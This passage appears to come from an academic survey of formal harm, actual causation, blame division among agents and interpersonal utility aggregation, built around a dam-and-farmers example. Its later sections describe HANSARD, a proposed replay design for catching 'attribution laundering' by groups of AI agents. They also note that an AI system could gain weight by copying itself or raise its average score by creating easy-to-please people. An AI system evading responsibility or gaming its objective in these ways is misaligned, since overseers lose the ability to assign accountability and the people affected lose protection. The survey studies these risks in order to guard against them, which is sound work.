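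The courtroom example shows that the extra weight needs a justification. Release is a natural default because the state has to justify detaining people, but neither gun is a default, so nothing justifies giving one of them half credit. The judge's preference may also be explained more simply by the burden bail puts on everyone who must pay it or wait in jail. Koch and colleagues accept that an ordinary utility function that penalizes one option can lead to the same choice. A judge who used such a function wouldn't need to know who would have been rearrested otherwise.

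Gelman and Mikhaeil's solution is to give each player a probability of surviving with each gun instead of a fixed outcome. Every player then has a better chance with the safer gun, so choosing it harms nobody. Koch and colleagues object that a score for outcomes that are certain can be extended to probabilities in many ways, and they show that two of these ways lead to different choices of gun.

The solution seems right about roulette, because if nobody spun a gun's cylinder, it is hard to believe there is a fact about how the gun would have fired. Patients may be different. If genes determine whom treatment 2 kills and whom the disease kills, then in every hundred patients, treatment 2 kills ten particular people who would have lived without it. If both depend on pure chance, treatment 2 cuts every patient's risk of death from 50% to 20%, and it is much less clear that any particular patient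 who died would have lived without it.

### What trials can show

People who want to give individual harm extra weight often can't measure it. Each patient in a trial gets only one treatment, so nobody observes how the same patient would have done on the other. The trial provides two death rates, d₁ with the treatment and d₀ without it. These allow us to calculate only a range for the share of patients who die with the treatment but would have lived without it:

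max(0, d₁ − d₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(d₁, 1 − d₀)

If the treatment raises the death rate, it must harm at least enough people to account for the rise. It can't harm more people than die after taking it, or more than would have lived without it.

Treatments 1 and 2 both have a d₁ of 0.2 and a d₀ of 0.5, so for either one the share of patients harmed could be anything from 0 to 20%. The death rates from a trial therefore aren't enough to distinguish the treatment that kills patients from the one that doesn't. We can distinguish them only because *Counterfactual harm* stipulates how each one works. Doctors would need other evidence, such as whether the patients died of the disease or of a reaction to the drug.

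At the dam we could calculate individual harm because we know what each action would do in each kind of weather. If we had only long records of Ana's utility after releases and after holds, with no record of the weather, the expected harm of a release could be anything from 2 to 14. It would be 2 if the years that were worst for her after a release would also have been worst after a hold. It is actually 14 because the wet years, which ruin her after a release, would have been her best after a hold. Her average gain is 11 in either case.

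Analysts who have only a range of possible values must decide how to act on it. Some choose the treatment whose worst possible result is least bad, and others choose the one that minimises their greatest possible regret. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that these two methods can recommend different treatments from the same data, however large the trial, while someone who compares averages doesn't have to choose between the methods.

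More data can narrow the range. Mueller and Pearl combine an invented trial with records of patients who chose whether to take the drug. In the trial, the drug lowers the death rate among men by 28 percentage points. By adding the records, they can work out that exactly 21% of men would die with the drug but live without it. They conclude that averages miss harm that a counterfactual analysis can detect.

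Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that averages detect the harm too, as long as we separate the men who would choose the drug from those who would refuse it. Their figures imply these deaths among 100 men:

| | Deaths if all take the drug | Deaths if none take it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 men who would choose it | 21 | 70 |
| 30 men who would refuse it | 30 | 9 |

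Giving the drug to all the men leads to 51 deaths, and giving it to none leads to 79. Letting each man choose leads to only 30. It also harms nobody, because all the men who choose the drug would have died without it. So the doctors don't have to decide how to weigh killing patients against saving them.

Sarvet and Stensrud prove a general version of this result for properly combined data of the same two kinds. Whenever the data prove that a treatment would kill somebody who would otherwise have lived, they also prove that it raises the average death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would refuse it. A counterfactual analysis therefore can't detect any harm that averages would miss. But the theorem is about proving that some harm exists, so a doctor can't use it to choose between treatments 1 and 2 when the trials prove no harm for either.

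Koch and colleagues cite a theorem that the utility functions we can always evaluate from such averages are those that score a patient's outcome under each treatment separately and then add the scores. When there are only two treatments, any function of this kind leads to the same choice as some ordinary utility function, one that ignores what would have happened under the other treatment. So if a rule for choosing between two treatments gives harm extra weight in a way that no ordinary utility function can match, averages won't always be enough to apply it.

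We can also get a single figure by making an assumption about how a patient's results under two treatments are related. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for programs that learn which treatments to choose. They define the harm rate of an action a, compared with a reference action a′, among people in condition x:

harm rate = P(outcome under a is worse than outcome under a′, given x)

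They also define a harm value, which is the average size of the loss. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total score, 30, but half of the eight operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total only to 29 but cuts the average harm rate from 1/2 to 1/4.

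The example gives each patient's result under both treatments, which real data never do. Li and colleagues therefore have to assume a correlation between the two results. To see how much depends on it, suppose that surgery is better than medication by 1 point on average, and that results under each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Their formula gives these harm rates for surgery:

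| Assumed correlation | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | about 1% |
| 0 | about 24% |
| −0.9 | about 30% |

A positive correlation is usually more plausible, because healthier patients tend to do better on any treatment. But 1% and 24% could lead to very different decisions, and no trial can show which is right. Li and colleagues recommend testing a range of correlations to see whether the conclusions change.

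### Three treatments in a circle

Comparing treatments by the number of patients they harm can also lead to contradictory advice. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with an invented example about tuberculosis. They score the possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes and scores | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
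| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant tuberculosis (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose doctors switch from one treatment to another whenever the switch benefits at least as many patients as it harms. Trials give only ranges for these shares, but the ranges are enough to apply the rule:

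| Switch | Share who benefit | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| From none to strong | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak to none | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

Doctors who follow the rule replace no treatment with strong antibiotics, strong antibiotics with weak ones, and weak antibiotics with no treatment, so they end up where they started. Interventionist harm can't lead to such a cycle, because it gives each treatment a single average. Here the averages are equal, so there is no reason to switch.

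The circle arises because the rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. When doctors switch from weak antibiotics to no treatment, most patients gain one point, from 3 to 4. A few lose far more, and a patient who would have recovered completely may die.

We can avoid the circle by comparing the expected harm of switching treatments with the expected harm of switching back, counting every loss at its full size. The harm of switching back equals the benefit of switching, so by the harm-benefit theorem the two harms differ by the difference in expected utility. The less harmful of two treatments is then always the one with the higher expected utility, so there can't be a circle. If a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are independent, switching from no treatment to strong treatment has equal expected benefit and harm, both about 0.83.

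Weighting gains and losses by size prevents circles only if the weights are proportional to size. If we instead count the square root of each gain and loss, losing 4 points is only twice as bad as losing 1, and the circle returns when outcomes are independent. Koch and colleagues show that a rule applying one scoring formula to every pair of options avoids circles in all cases only if it always favours the option with the higher average on some ordinary utility function.

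In the example, each switch's expected benefit equals its expected harm, so giving harm any extra weight rules out every switch. This prevents circles, but doctors keep whichever treatment they are already using. *Counterfactual harm* compares every option with the same default, which gives each option a single score and also prevents circles, but the result still depends on which default we choose.

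Expected utility depends heavily on how much worse we judge one outcome to be than another. If the six outcomes have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. If they have utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed. Counting patients requires such a judgement too, although its appeal is that it seems not to. It treats all gains and losses as equal, which is much less plausible than either set of utilities.

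Koch and colleagues reply that the circle of preferences isn't a real contradiction. They treat choosing strong antibiotics over no treatment as a different option from choosing them over weak antibiotics, which makes the preferences consistent. That seems correct, but it doesn't help a hospital that can offer only one of the three and wants to know which is best.

Koch and colleagues also describe a way to judge all the options together. For example, we could score each option by how many of the other two it would beat for the same patient, on average. If outcomes are independent, giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so giving no treatment comes first. But if weak antibiotics didn't exist, strong antibiotics would come first, since they beat giving no treatment for 7 patients in 12. The hospital's choice between the top two would therefore depend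 on whether weak antibiotics existed, even though it wouldn't use them in either case.

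## Attributing harm when several agents act

So far, the outcome has depended only on the dam controller's action and the weather. Now suppose a second dam stands on a tributary that joins the river above Ana's farm, and its controller must also hold or release water. Everyone knows the year will be wet. Ana gets 10 if the river floods and 80 if it doesn't, and her threshold is still 30, so the danger an action poses to her is the amount by which it raises the probability of a flood.

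Let q be the probability that the second dam releases its water, whatever the first does. If the river floods only when both dams release, a release by the first raises the probability of a flood from 0 to q. If one release is enough to cause a flood, a release by the first raises the probability from q to 1, an increase of 1 − q.

| q | Danger of the first dam's release if both are needed | Danger if either is enough |
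|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

To find the danger from the two dams together, we have to compare both releasing with both holding, rather than add the dangers of the separate releases. Suppose both dams are sure to release. If either release is enough to flood Ana's fields, each has a danger of 0, so the total is 0 even though the flood is certain. If both releases are needed, each has a danger of 1, so the total is 2 for a single flood. Comparing both releasing with both holding gives a danger of 1 in either case.

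The problem gets worse with larger groups. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least ten of them overfish. One fisherman's choice changes the outcome only if exactly nine of the other 99 overfish. If each of the others independently overfishes with probability 0.1, the chance of this is about 13%. If each does so with probability 0.5, the chance is practically 0, and every fisherman can truthfully say that his own overfishing adds almost no danger.

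A danger of 0 is still correct as a forecast of what the first controller can change, because holding back its water won't save Ana's crop if the other dam is going to release anyway. But after the flood Ana will want to know who caused it, and she can't learn that from the forecast.

### Overdetermination and preemption

The usual legal test is whether the outcome would have happened "but for" the act. It works well if the flood needed both releases, because either controller could have prevented it. If either release alone was enough, the river would have flooded without the other, so neither release passes the test. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

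*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) scores a moving agent by how much its movement reduces the moves open to another agent. In one example, two agents accelerate from opposite sides towards a third standing still between them. Both get a score of 0, because if either had moved normally, the other would still have hit the third.

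Preemption is different because one cause takes effect before the other. Suppose the first dam's water covers Ana's fields at noon, and the second dam's water, which would have flooded them anyway, arrives at one o'clock. Most people would say that the first dam flooded her fields. Under the but-for test, neither dam did, because the other dam's water alone would have flooded them.

Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to choose whether to bomb a camp that may belong to rebels or to refugees. It bombs the camp, which turns out to hold refugees, but the rebels were about to kill them all anyway. On the counterfactual comparative account, the bombing therefore didn't harm the refugees. That is very hard to accept, and it would give whoever sent the drone an excuse that depends entirely on the rebels' plans.

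### The conditions for an actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better test in 2001, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The test needs a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each that shows how its value depends on the others. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

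1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. We can find some set of other variables (possibly none) such that, if we hold them at the values they actually had and change the event, the outcome doesn't happen.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

The first condition stops us from blaming a flood on a release that never took place. The third removes irrelevant details. Without it, if a dropped cigarette caused a fire, the combination of dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. The second condition is the main test of causation. If we hold nothing fixed, it is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause.

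When the flood needs both releases, each release is therefore an actual cause.

When the first dam's water arrives at noon, the model must include a variable for whether the second dam's water floods the fields. The second dam's water doesn't flood them, because they are already under water. If we hold fixed that the second dam's water doesn't flood the fields, they would have stayed dry if the first dam hadn't released its water, so the first dam's release is an actual cause. The second dam's release isn't an actual cause, because the fields would have flooded without it, whatever else we held fixed.

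When either release is enough to cause a flood and the water from both arrives at the same time, neither release passes the test alone. The only other fact we could hold fixed is that the other dam released, and that release is enough for a flood. If we change both releases, the flood doesn't happen, so the two together are the cause, and Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. Similarly, if all 100 fishermen overfish, any 91 of them together are a cause, because the remaining nine wouldn't have killed off the fish.

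Earlier versions of the definition let us change the other variables to values they never had. If we suppose that the second dam had held its water, the first dam's release would determine whether the river flooded. On those versions, each dam is a cause by itself. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the structural definition with the NESS test of the legal scholar Richard Wright. The NESS test also counts each dam as a cause, because it requires only that an act be a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

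That may seem the better verdict, but the earlier versions of the definition also count too many things as causes. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the intended victim drinks it and survives. The earlier versions count the antidote as a cause of the survival because it would have saved the victim if the coffee had been poisoned. The modified definition counts it only as part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to use the poison.

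Halpern also considers two companies that pollute a river and kill the fish. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, because A's pollution alone was enough and B's was not. The law would typically treat B as having contributed. Halpern suggests handling this with a separate measure of blame, which accounts for B's uncertainty about how much A would dump.

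Which releases count as causes also depends on which variables the model contains. In the case where either release is enough, suppose we add three variables, one each for a flood from the first dam's water only, from the second's only, and from both. Both dams released water, so the first two kinds of flood didn't happen. If we hold those two variables at "no" and suppose that the first dam hadn't released its water, there is no flood, so the first dam's release becomes a cause by itself, and so does the second's by the same reasoning. If we instead add only the variable for a flood from the second dam's water alone, the first dam's release becomes the sole cause, and the second's isn't part of any cause.

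Halpern considers this an advantage, because the variables reflect what the modeller cares about. In a dispute it is also a weakness, since a lawyer for the second dam's owner could choose the model in which the first dam is to blame. A reasonable safeguard would be to model the two dams alike unless evidence distinguishes them, such as a record of which dam's water arrived first.

### Harm that prevents something worse

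Beckers and colleagues define harm in terms of actual causation. Under their definition, an act harms a person if the act, rather than some alternative, caused an outcome rather than a better one, and the outcome's utility is below the person's default utility.

This can count a rescue as a harm. In their example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and has no time to alert its driver, Bob. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, which gives him a utility of 0.5. His utility would have been 0 if the car had done nothing and hit the stationary car, and 1 if he had escaped unhurt. The car didn't hit the stationary car. If we hold that fixed and suppose that it hadn't hit the fence either, Bob would have been unhurt, so hitting the fence counts as harming him.

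Beckers and colleagues deal with this by adding a category called strict harm. An act does strict harm only if the alternative wouldn't have turned out worse, so hitting the fence harms Bob but doesn't strictly harm him. Bob may disagree, because he thinks he could have swerved around the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the failure to alert him makes the harm strict.

The distinction matters if someone uses harm to choose between actions. With Bob's default at 1, the formula in *Quantifying Harm* gives a harm of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for hitting the fence. It also gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for doing nothing, because hitting the fence was the best alternative. A car that minimised harm by this formula would have no reason to prefer the fence, even though Bob is better off if the car hits it. Actual causation seems better suited to working out afterwards who caused what than to deciding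 what to do.

### The two treatments again

The choice of causal test explains much of the disagreement about the two treatments with equal death rates (treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and doesn't affect the rest, and treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the rest):

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 20 | 20 |
| Harmed, according to *Counterfactual harm* | 0 | 10 |
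| Harmed, according to *Quantifying Harm* | 16 | 20 |

The gap for treatment 2 comes from preemption. Half of the patients it kills would have died of the disease anyway, so *Counterfactual harm* leaves them out. But treatment 2 kills them before the disease can, just as the first dam's water reached the fields before the second's, so *Quantifying Harm* counts all 20.

The gap for treatment 1 arises because *Counterfactual harm* compares it only with no treatment, while *Quantifying Harm* also compares it with treatment 2. If the treatments' effects are independent, treatment 2 would have cured 80% of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, or 16% of all patients. The other 4% would have died with either treatment, whatever facts we held fixed, so treatment 1 didn't cause their deaths.

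The two papers also use different defaults. *Quantifying Harm* sets the default utility to the utility of being cured, because effective treatments exist, so every death a treatment causes counts in full.

Giving no treatment is also harmful on this approach. Half of untreated patients die, and at least one of the treatments would have saved 92% of those who die, so on the same assumptions giving no treatment harms 46% of patients.

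The 16% is a strange kind of harm, though, because treatment 1 would count as harming nobody if the manufacturer withdrew treatment 2, even though its effect on every patient would be the same. The figures also put the 20% of patients whom a drug killed on the same scale as the 16% whom another drug would have saved. Anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to save will want to see the two separately.

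These calculations can be slow when there are many variables. *Quantifying Harm* proves that deciding whether an act harmed someone is DP-complete and that computing the amount of harm is FP^NP[log n]-complete, so both probably take time exponential in the number of variables. Many practical models, though, are small enough to check every case.

### Dividing harm among a group

If two dams together cause a flood that neither causes alone, nobody seems to owe Ana anything. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) calls it a "causal responsibility gap" when a group has causal responsibility but none of its members does. It fills the gap by measuring the effect of the group as a whole. This identifies the two dams as causally responsible as a pair, but doesn't determine how much of the harm to attribute to each.

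Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure an agent's responsibility by how close its act came to being decisive. The degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's six voters was decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one voter became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Each dam has a responsibility of 1 if the flood needed both releases and 1/2 if either was enough. To account for what an agent knew, Chockler and Halpern define its degree of blame as its expected responsibility over the situations it considers possible.

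Two dams can each have a responsibility of 1 for the same flood, so these degrees can't serve as shares of the harm. To get shares that add up to the whole, many researchers use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. An agent's share is how much the harm falls when we remove that agent, averaged over every order in which we could remove the agents one at a time. If the flood needed both dams' releases, the first removal prevents it, and if either release was enough, only the second removal does. Each dam is removed first in one of the two possible orders and second in the other, so each gets half the harm in both cases.

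Applied to the polluted river, the methods give these results:

| Amount that kills the fish | Actual cause | Responsibility of A and B | Shapley shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A, and also B | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| 80 kg | A | 1 and either 0 or 1/2 | 1 and 0 |
| 50 kg | A and B together | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

In the middle row, B's responsibility is 1/2 if A could have dumped an amount, such as 50 kilograms, that would have made B's pollution decisive. If A could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing, B's responsibility is 0. It is odd that B's responsibility depends on which amounts another company could have dumped.

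Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value to divide blame. They first work out the blame of a whole group from how far its members could have reduced the probability of the outcome by coordinating, with a discount for the cost:

group blame = reduction in probability × (N − extra cost) / N

N is larger than any of the costs and controls how much the cost matters. The group's blame is the highest value across all feasible ways of coordinating. If no two fishermen speak the same language, coordination is almost impossible and the group has little blame. If they could easily have agreed to fine anyone who overfished, the group has a lot. If the group's blame is 1 and its 100 members are in identical positions, each fisherman's blame is 0.01, which is small but no longer practically 0.

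They then set three requirements for dividing the blame. The shares must add up to the group's blame, and renaming the agents must not change their shares. If an agent adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one scenario as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the Shapley value meets all three requirements.

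One agent's blame can rise while the group's falls. In one example, five members of a seven-person committee vote against a bill that needs four votes. One of the five believes that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting for it and that the members could have raised these chances by putting pressure on each other. Given her beliefs, the group's blame is about 0.39 and her own is 0.073. If she had thought pressure would be less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise to 0.079, because changing her own vote would have mattered more.

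The philosopher David Cooper argued in 1968 that blame can't always be divided. No ingredient of a stew is responsible for a definite fraction of the flavour, because the flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, and he thought some wrongs by groups were similar. Cooper would presumably reject the requirement that the shares add up. His point has some force here, because the equal shares for the two dams come from their symmetry and don't describe any physical half of the flood. Courts can still compensate Ana without settling this. Under joint and several liability, she can recover the full amount from either dam's operator, who can then seek part of it from the other.

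The evidence on whether people judge this way is mixed. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within groups better than a simple counterfactual model did. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study of several agents deciding in sequence, in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgements.

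### Replaying a run without some of the agents

HANSARD is a proposed design for investigating harm by groups of AI agents that use tools, message each other and delegate tasks. Sardianos and colleagues worry mainly about what they call attribution laundering, which means deliberately overdetermining a harm by spreading the harmful act over interchangeable agents until none of them passes the but-for test.

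The design requires a record of everything needed to run the system again, including random seeds, model versions and the responses of tools. After an incident, investigators replay the run many times with some agents suppressed. The effect of suppressing a set S of agents is:

v(S) = P(harm in the full replay) − P(harm in the replay without S)

The remaining agents can compensate, so if one agent would have stepped in for another, suppressing either has no effect. The investigators therefore also replay the run with some recorded events held fixed, as in Halpern's second condition. They count an agent as a cause if suppressing it in such a replay reduces the probability of harm by clearly more than a threshold they state with the finding.

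Finally, they compare the effect of suppressing all the agents together with the total effect of suppressing them one at a time:

ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)) / v(all agents)

Sardianos and colleagues call ρ the synergy residual. If either dam's release is enough for a flood, the harm disappears only when we suppress both releases, and ρ is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. If both releases are needed, ρ is (1 − 2)/1 = −1. Sardianos and colleagues warn against treating 1 − ρ as the fraction of the harm that individuals account for. When both releases are needed, 1 − ρ is 2, which is too large to be a fraction of the harm.

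Nobody has yet tested HANSARD, which Sardianos and colleagues describe as "an architecture, not a system". They say that ρ is uncalibrated and that its behaviour is unstudied when only some agents are interchangeable. A simple example suggests that this could be a serious problem. Suppose three dams release water, and a flood happens only if the third and at least one of the first two release. Suppressing the third dam's release would prevent the flood, but suppressing either of the others alone would not, so ρ is 0. It would also be 0 if the third dam had caused the flood by itself, so ρ doesn't show that the first two were involved. The Shapley shares, which HANSARD also reports, do show this, since they are 2/3 for the third dam and 1/6 for each of the others.

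Replays may also be unreliable. If a company runs its agents on another firm's model and that firm changes the model without notice, a replay may not show how the original agents would have behaved. Sardianos and colleagues call when a replay is valid the largest gap in their proposal. A separate warning signal, meant to catch laundering while the system is running, could raise many false alarms, because a company that keeps spare agents for reliability has the same structure as one hiding responsibility.

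### When the other agents respond

For the first table, we assumed that the second dam releases with the same probability whatever the first dam does. If the second controller responds to the first, we need to know its policy (the rule by which it chooses) or work the policy out from its utility function.

Suppose that the river floods only if both dams release, and that each controller gets 90 for releasing and 40 for holding, but loses 70 in fines if there is a flood. The second controller's utilities are:

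| | Second dam holds | Second dam releases |
|---|---|---|
| First dam holds | 40 | 90 |
| First dam releases | 40 | 20 |

If the second controller sees what the first has done before it chooses, it will hold when the first releases and release when the first holds. The river then never floods, so the first dam's release has a danger of 0. If the second controller has already irreversibly committed to releasing, the same act has a danger of 1. The danger would also be 1 if the second controller didn't have to pay the fines, because it would then always release.

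*Discovering Agents* (2022) distinguishes pre-policy interventions, which agents learn about before they choose their policies, from post-policy interventions, which come too late for them to adapt. A claim about how dangerous an act is must specify which kind of intervention the act is. In larger groups, the news may reach only some agents in time. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) provides a set of basic interventions from which an analyst can build more complicated ones.

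Now suppose that the two controllers choose at the same time. Game theorists usually predict an equilibrium, a set of policies such that no agent can do better by changing only its own. This game has three:

| Equilibrium | q | Danger of the first dam's release |
|---|---|---|
| First dam releases, second holds | 0 | 0 |
| First dam holds, second releases | 1 | 1 |
| Each releases with probability 5/7 | 5/7 | about 0.71 |

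In the third equilibrium, releasing has an expected utility of 90 − 70 × 5/7 = 40, the same as holding, so neither controller gains by changing its policy. The controllers' utilities alone don't determine which of the three equilibria will happen, so the danger of the release could be 0, 5/7 or 1.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, deal with this by asking about all the equilibria at once, for example whether an act would raise an agent's expected payoff in every one of them. If we ask whether the first dam's release is dangerous to Ana in every equilibrium, the answer is no. If we ask whether it is dangerous in at least one, the answer is yes. Both answers are correct, but a range from 0 to 1 is little use to a farmer deciding whether to move her equipment. Evidence about the controllers' habits would help her more. If the first dam has released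 in every wet year for twenty years and the second has always held, a danger close to 0 is the sensible forecast. (The first controller might also announce its release in order to make the other hold, which comes close to a threat.)

Actual causation can also be hard to judge when one agent responds to another. Halpern describes an assassin who poisons a cup of coffee only because he knows the bodyguard has already put in an antidote. The victim drinks it and survives. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote is an actual cause of the survival. But the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote. Halpern's remedy is to ignore comparisons with situations that are less normal than what actually happened, such as the assassin using poison when there is no antidote. To apply this remedy to the dams, an investigator would first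 have to decide what counts as a normal response by one controller to the other.

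## Putting utilities on one scale and adding them

The dam's controller can take only one action, but the best action differs for Ana and Ben. The simplest way to choose is to add the farmers' expected utilities. Holding the water gives a total of 52 + 74 = 126 and releasing it gives 63 + 57 = 120, so holding is better by 6.

This result depends on the scales. Ana's unit is arbitrary, so we can double all her utilities without changing any choice she would make. The totals are then 178 for holding and 183 for releasing. On the original scales, releasing raises Ana's utility by 11 and lowers Ben's by 17, so it has the higher total whenever one of her units counts for more than 17/11, or about 1.55, of his. The farmers' choices between lotteries don't determine how many of his units one of hers counts for.

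The result also depends on whose utilities we add. If we include the controller's objective, the totals become 166 for holding and 210 for releasing. If the controller is a program, its objective then overrides the combined interests of two people, even though the program may have no interests itself.

### Comparing people directly

People compare each other's utilities all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) gives the example of wondering which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. He separates comparisons of utility differences, such as how much each friend would gain from the ticket, from comparisons of utility levels, such as which friend is happier overall.

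To add utilities, we only need to compare differences between them. If we add 10 to all of Ana's utilities, both totals rise by 10 and holding is still better by 6. The philosopher John Rawls wanted to judge a society by how its worst-off members fare, which requires comparing levels. A rule based only on the lower of the two farmers' expected utilities favours releasing, by 57 to 52. After we add 10 to Ana's utilities, it favours holding, by 62 to 57.

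Harsanyi proposes an "extended utility function" to explain how we could compare different people's utilities. It calculates a person's utility from her circumstances and the psychological characteristics that explain her tastes. Because those characteristics account for all the differences between people, the function is the same for everyone. Nobody knows this function, so in practice we estimate it roughly. Harsanyi expects serious mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but says a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. His hardest case is a group who claim to love a very esoteric kind of abstract art, because an observer who gets nothing from it may be unable to tell whether they really enjoy it.

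This seems right about floods and failed crops. The claim that losing a harvest is worse for Ben than wet boots are for Ana deserves more confidence than most theories that would forbid the comparison. But the dam requires a finer judgement, about whether Ana's unit is worth more or less than 1.55 of Ben's. Only Ana and Ben know much about that, and they want opposite answers. If the controller relies on what they tell it, Ana has a reason to claim that everything matters twice as much to her as it does.

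Even accurate comparisons of utility can have disturbing results. Suppose one agent really does get a thousand times as much utility as anyone else from every litre of water. To maximise total utility, we would have to give that agent nearly all the water. Robert Nozick called such a being a "utility monster".

### Giving everyone the same range

We can avoid judging people's feelings by setting each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Economists call adding such utilities relative utilitarianism. Ana's utilities run from 10 to 80 and Ben's from 20 to 80, so the totals are:

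- Hold: (52 − 10)/70 + (74 − 20)/60 = 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50
- Release: (63 − 10)/70 + (57 − 20)/60 = 0.76 + 0.62 = 1.37 (after rounding)

Ana can no longer gain by doubling her utilities, and a utility monster can add at most 1 to the total. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) recommends this scale for an AI system that serves many people and compares it to "one person, one vote".

The equal range also makes small stakes count as much as large ones. Suppose an angler slightly prefers a high river and has nothing else at stake. He scores 0 if the controller holds the water and 1 if it releases it. The totals become 1.50 for holding and 2.37 for releasing, so his slight preference makes releasing the higher-scoring choice even though Ben's harvest is at stake.

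We could instead measure each range over everything that might happen in a person's life, which would reduce the angler's stake to almost nothing but let outcomes unrelated to the dam affect the answer. Suppose we include a fire that would leave Ben with a utility of −40. Neither action makes a fire more likely, but Ben's range grows from 60 to 120, which halves the weight of his losses. The totals become 1.55 for holding and 1.57 for releasing.

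People can still exaggerate on this scale by misreporting the spacing between outcomes. Ana could claim that anything below 70 is as bad for her as a flood, and that 70 is as good as 80. Her scores would then be 0.2 for holding and 0.8 for releasing. The totals would be 1.10 for holding and 1.42 for releasing, so she would get the release by lying. Ben can respond by claiming that anything below 80 is as bad for him as a ruined crop. The totals would then be 0.90 and 1.00, and Ana would still win, because her outcomes leave more room for exaggeration.

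Another method gives everyone's utilities the same variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If we count each of a farmer's six outcomes in the dam table once, the standard deviation is about 28 for Ana and 21 for Ben. Dividing each farmer's expected utilities by that farmer's standard deviation and then adding gives totals of 5.31 for holding and 4.91 for releasing.

This method uses all the outcomes, not just the two extremes, so a single fire has less influence. But it favours agents with narrow concerns. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. An agent that cares only about avoiding one of them has a standard deviation of about 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so avoiding that outcome counts for about 10 after we divide by the standard deviation. An agent that likes half of the outcomes and dislikes the rest has a standard deviation of 0.5, so getting what it wants counts for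 only 2. An agent could therefore gain influence by pretending to care about only one outcome.

We would also have to decide which outcomes to include and how often to count each one. If we measured the variance over the two actions' expected utilities instead of over the six outcomes, Ana's gain and Ben's loss would each count as 2, so the farmers would tie.

Choosing a method means deciding how much people's gains and losses should count against each other. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that several well-known methods, including the 0-to-1 scale, are the same sum with different units. For a fixed group of people choosing once, it seems reasonable to start with the 0-to-1 scale, check whether other plausible scales give the same answer, and report any that don't. Holding is better on three of the scales above, but worse if Ana's unit is worth twice Ben's.

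### Copies and changing membership

A program's owner might be able to increase the program's influence on a sum at almost no cost by copying it. Suppose we give the controller's program a tenth of a farmer's weight on the 0-to-1 scale. It adds 0.1 to the total for releasing, bringing it to 1.47, which is still below the 1.50 for holding. If the company runs a second copy and we count both, the total for releasing rises to 1.57, and releasing wins.

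Averaging doesn't help, because dividing both totals by the number of members doesn't change which action scores higher. We could give all copies of a program one share between them. This works while the copies are identical, but if they later develop different objectives, we would have to decide when a copy becomes a separate member.

An AI system that maximises a sum or an average may also have a reason to change who belongs to the group. Hibbard's proposed system averages the values of the people who exist when it makes its plans. If it included people who would exist later, it could raise its score by creating people who were easy to please.

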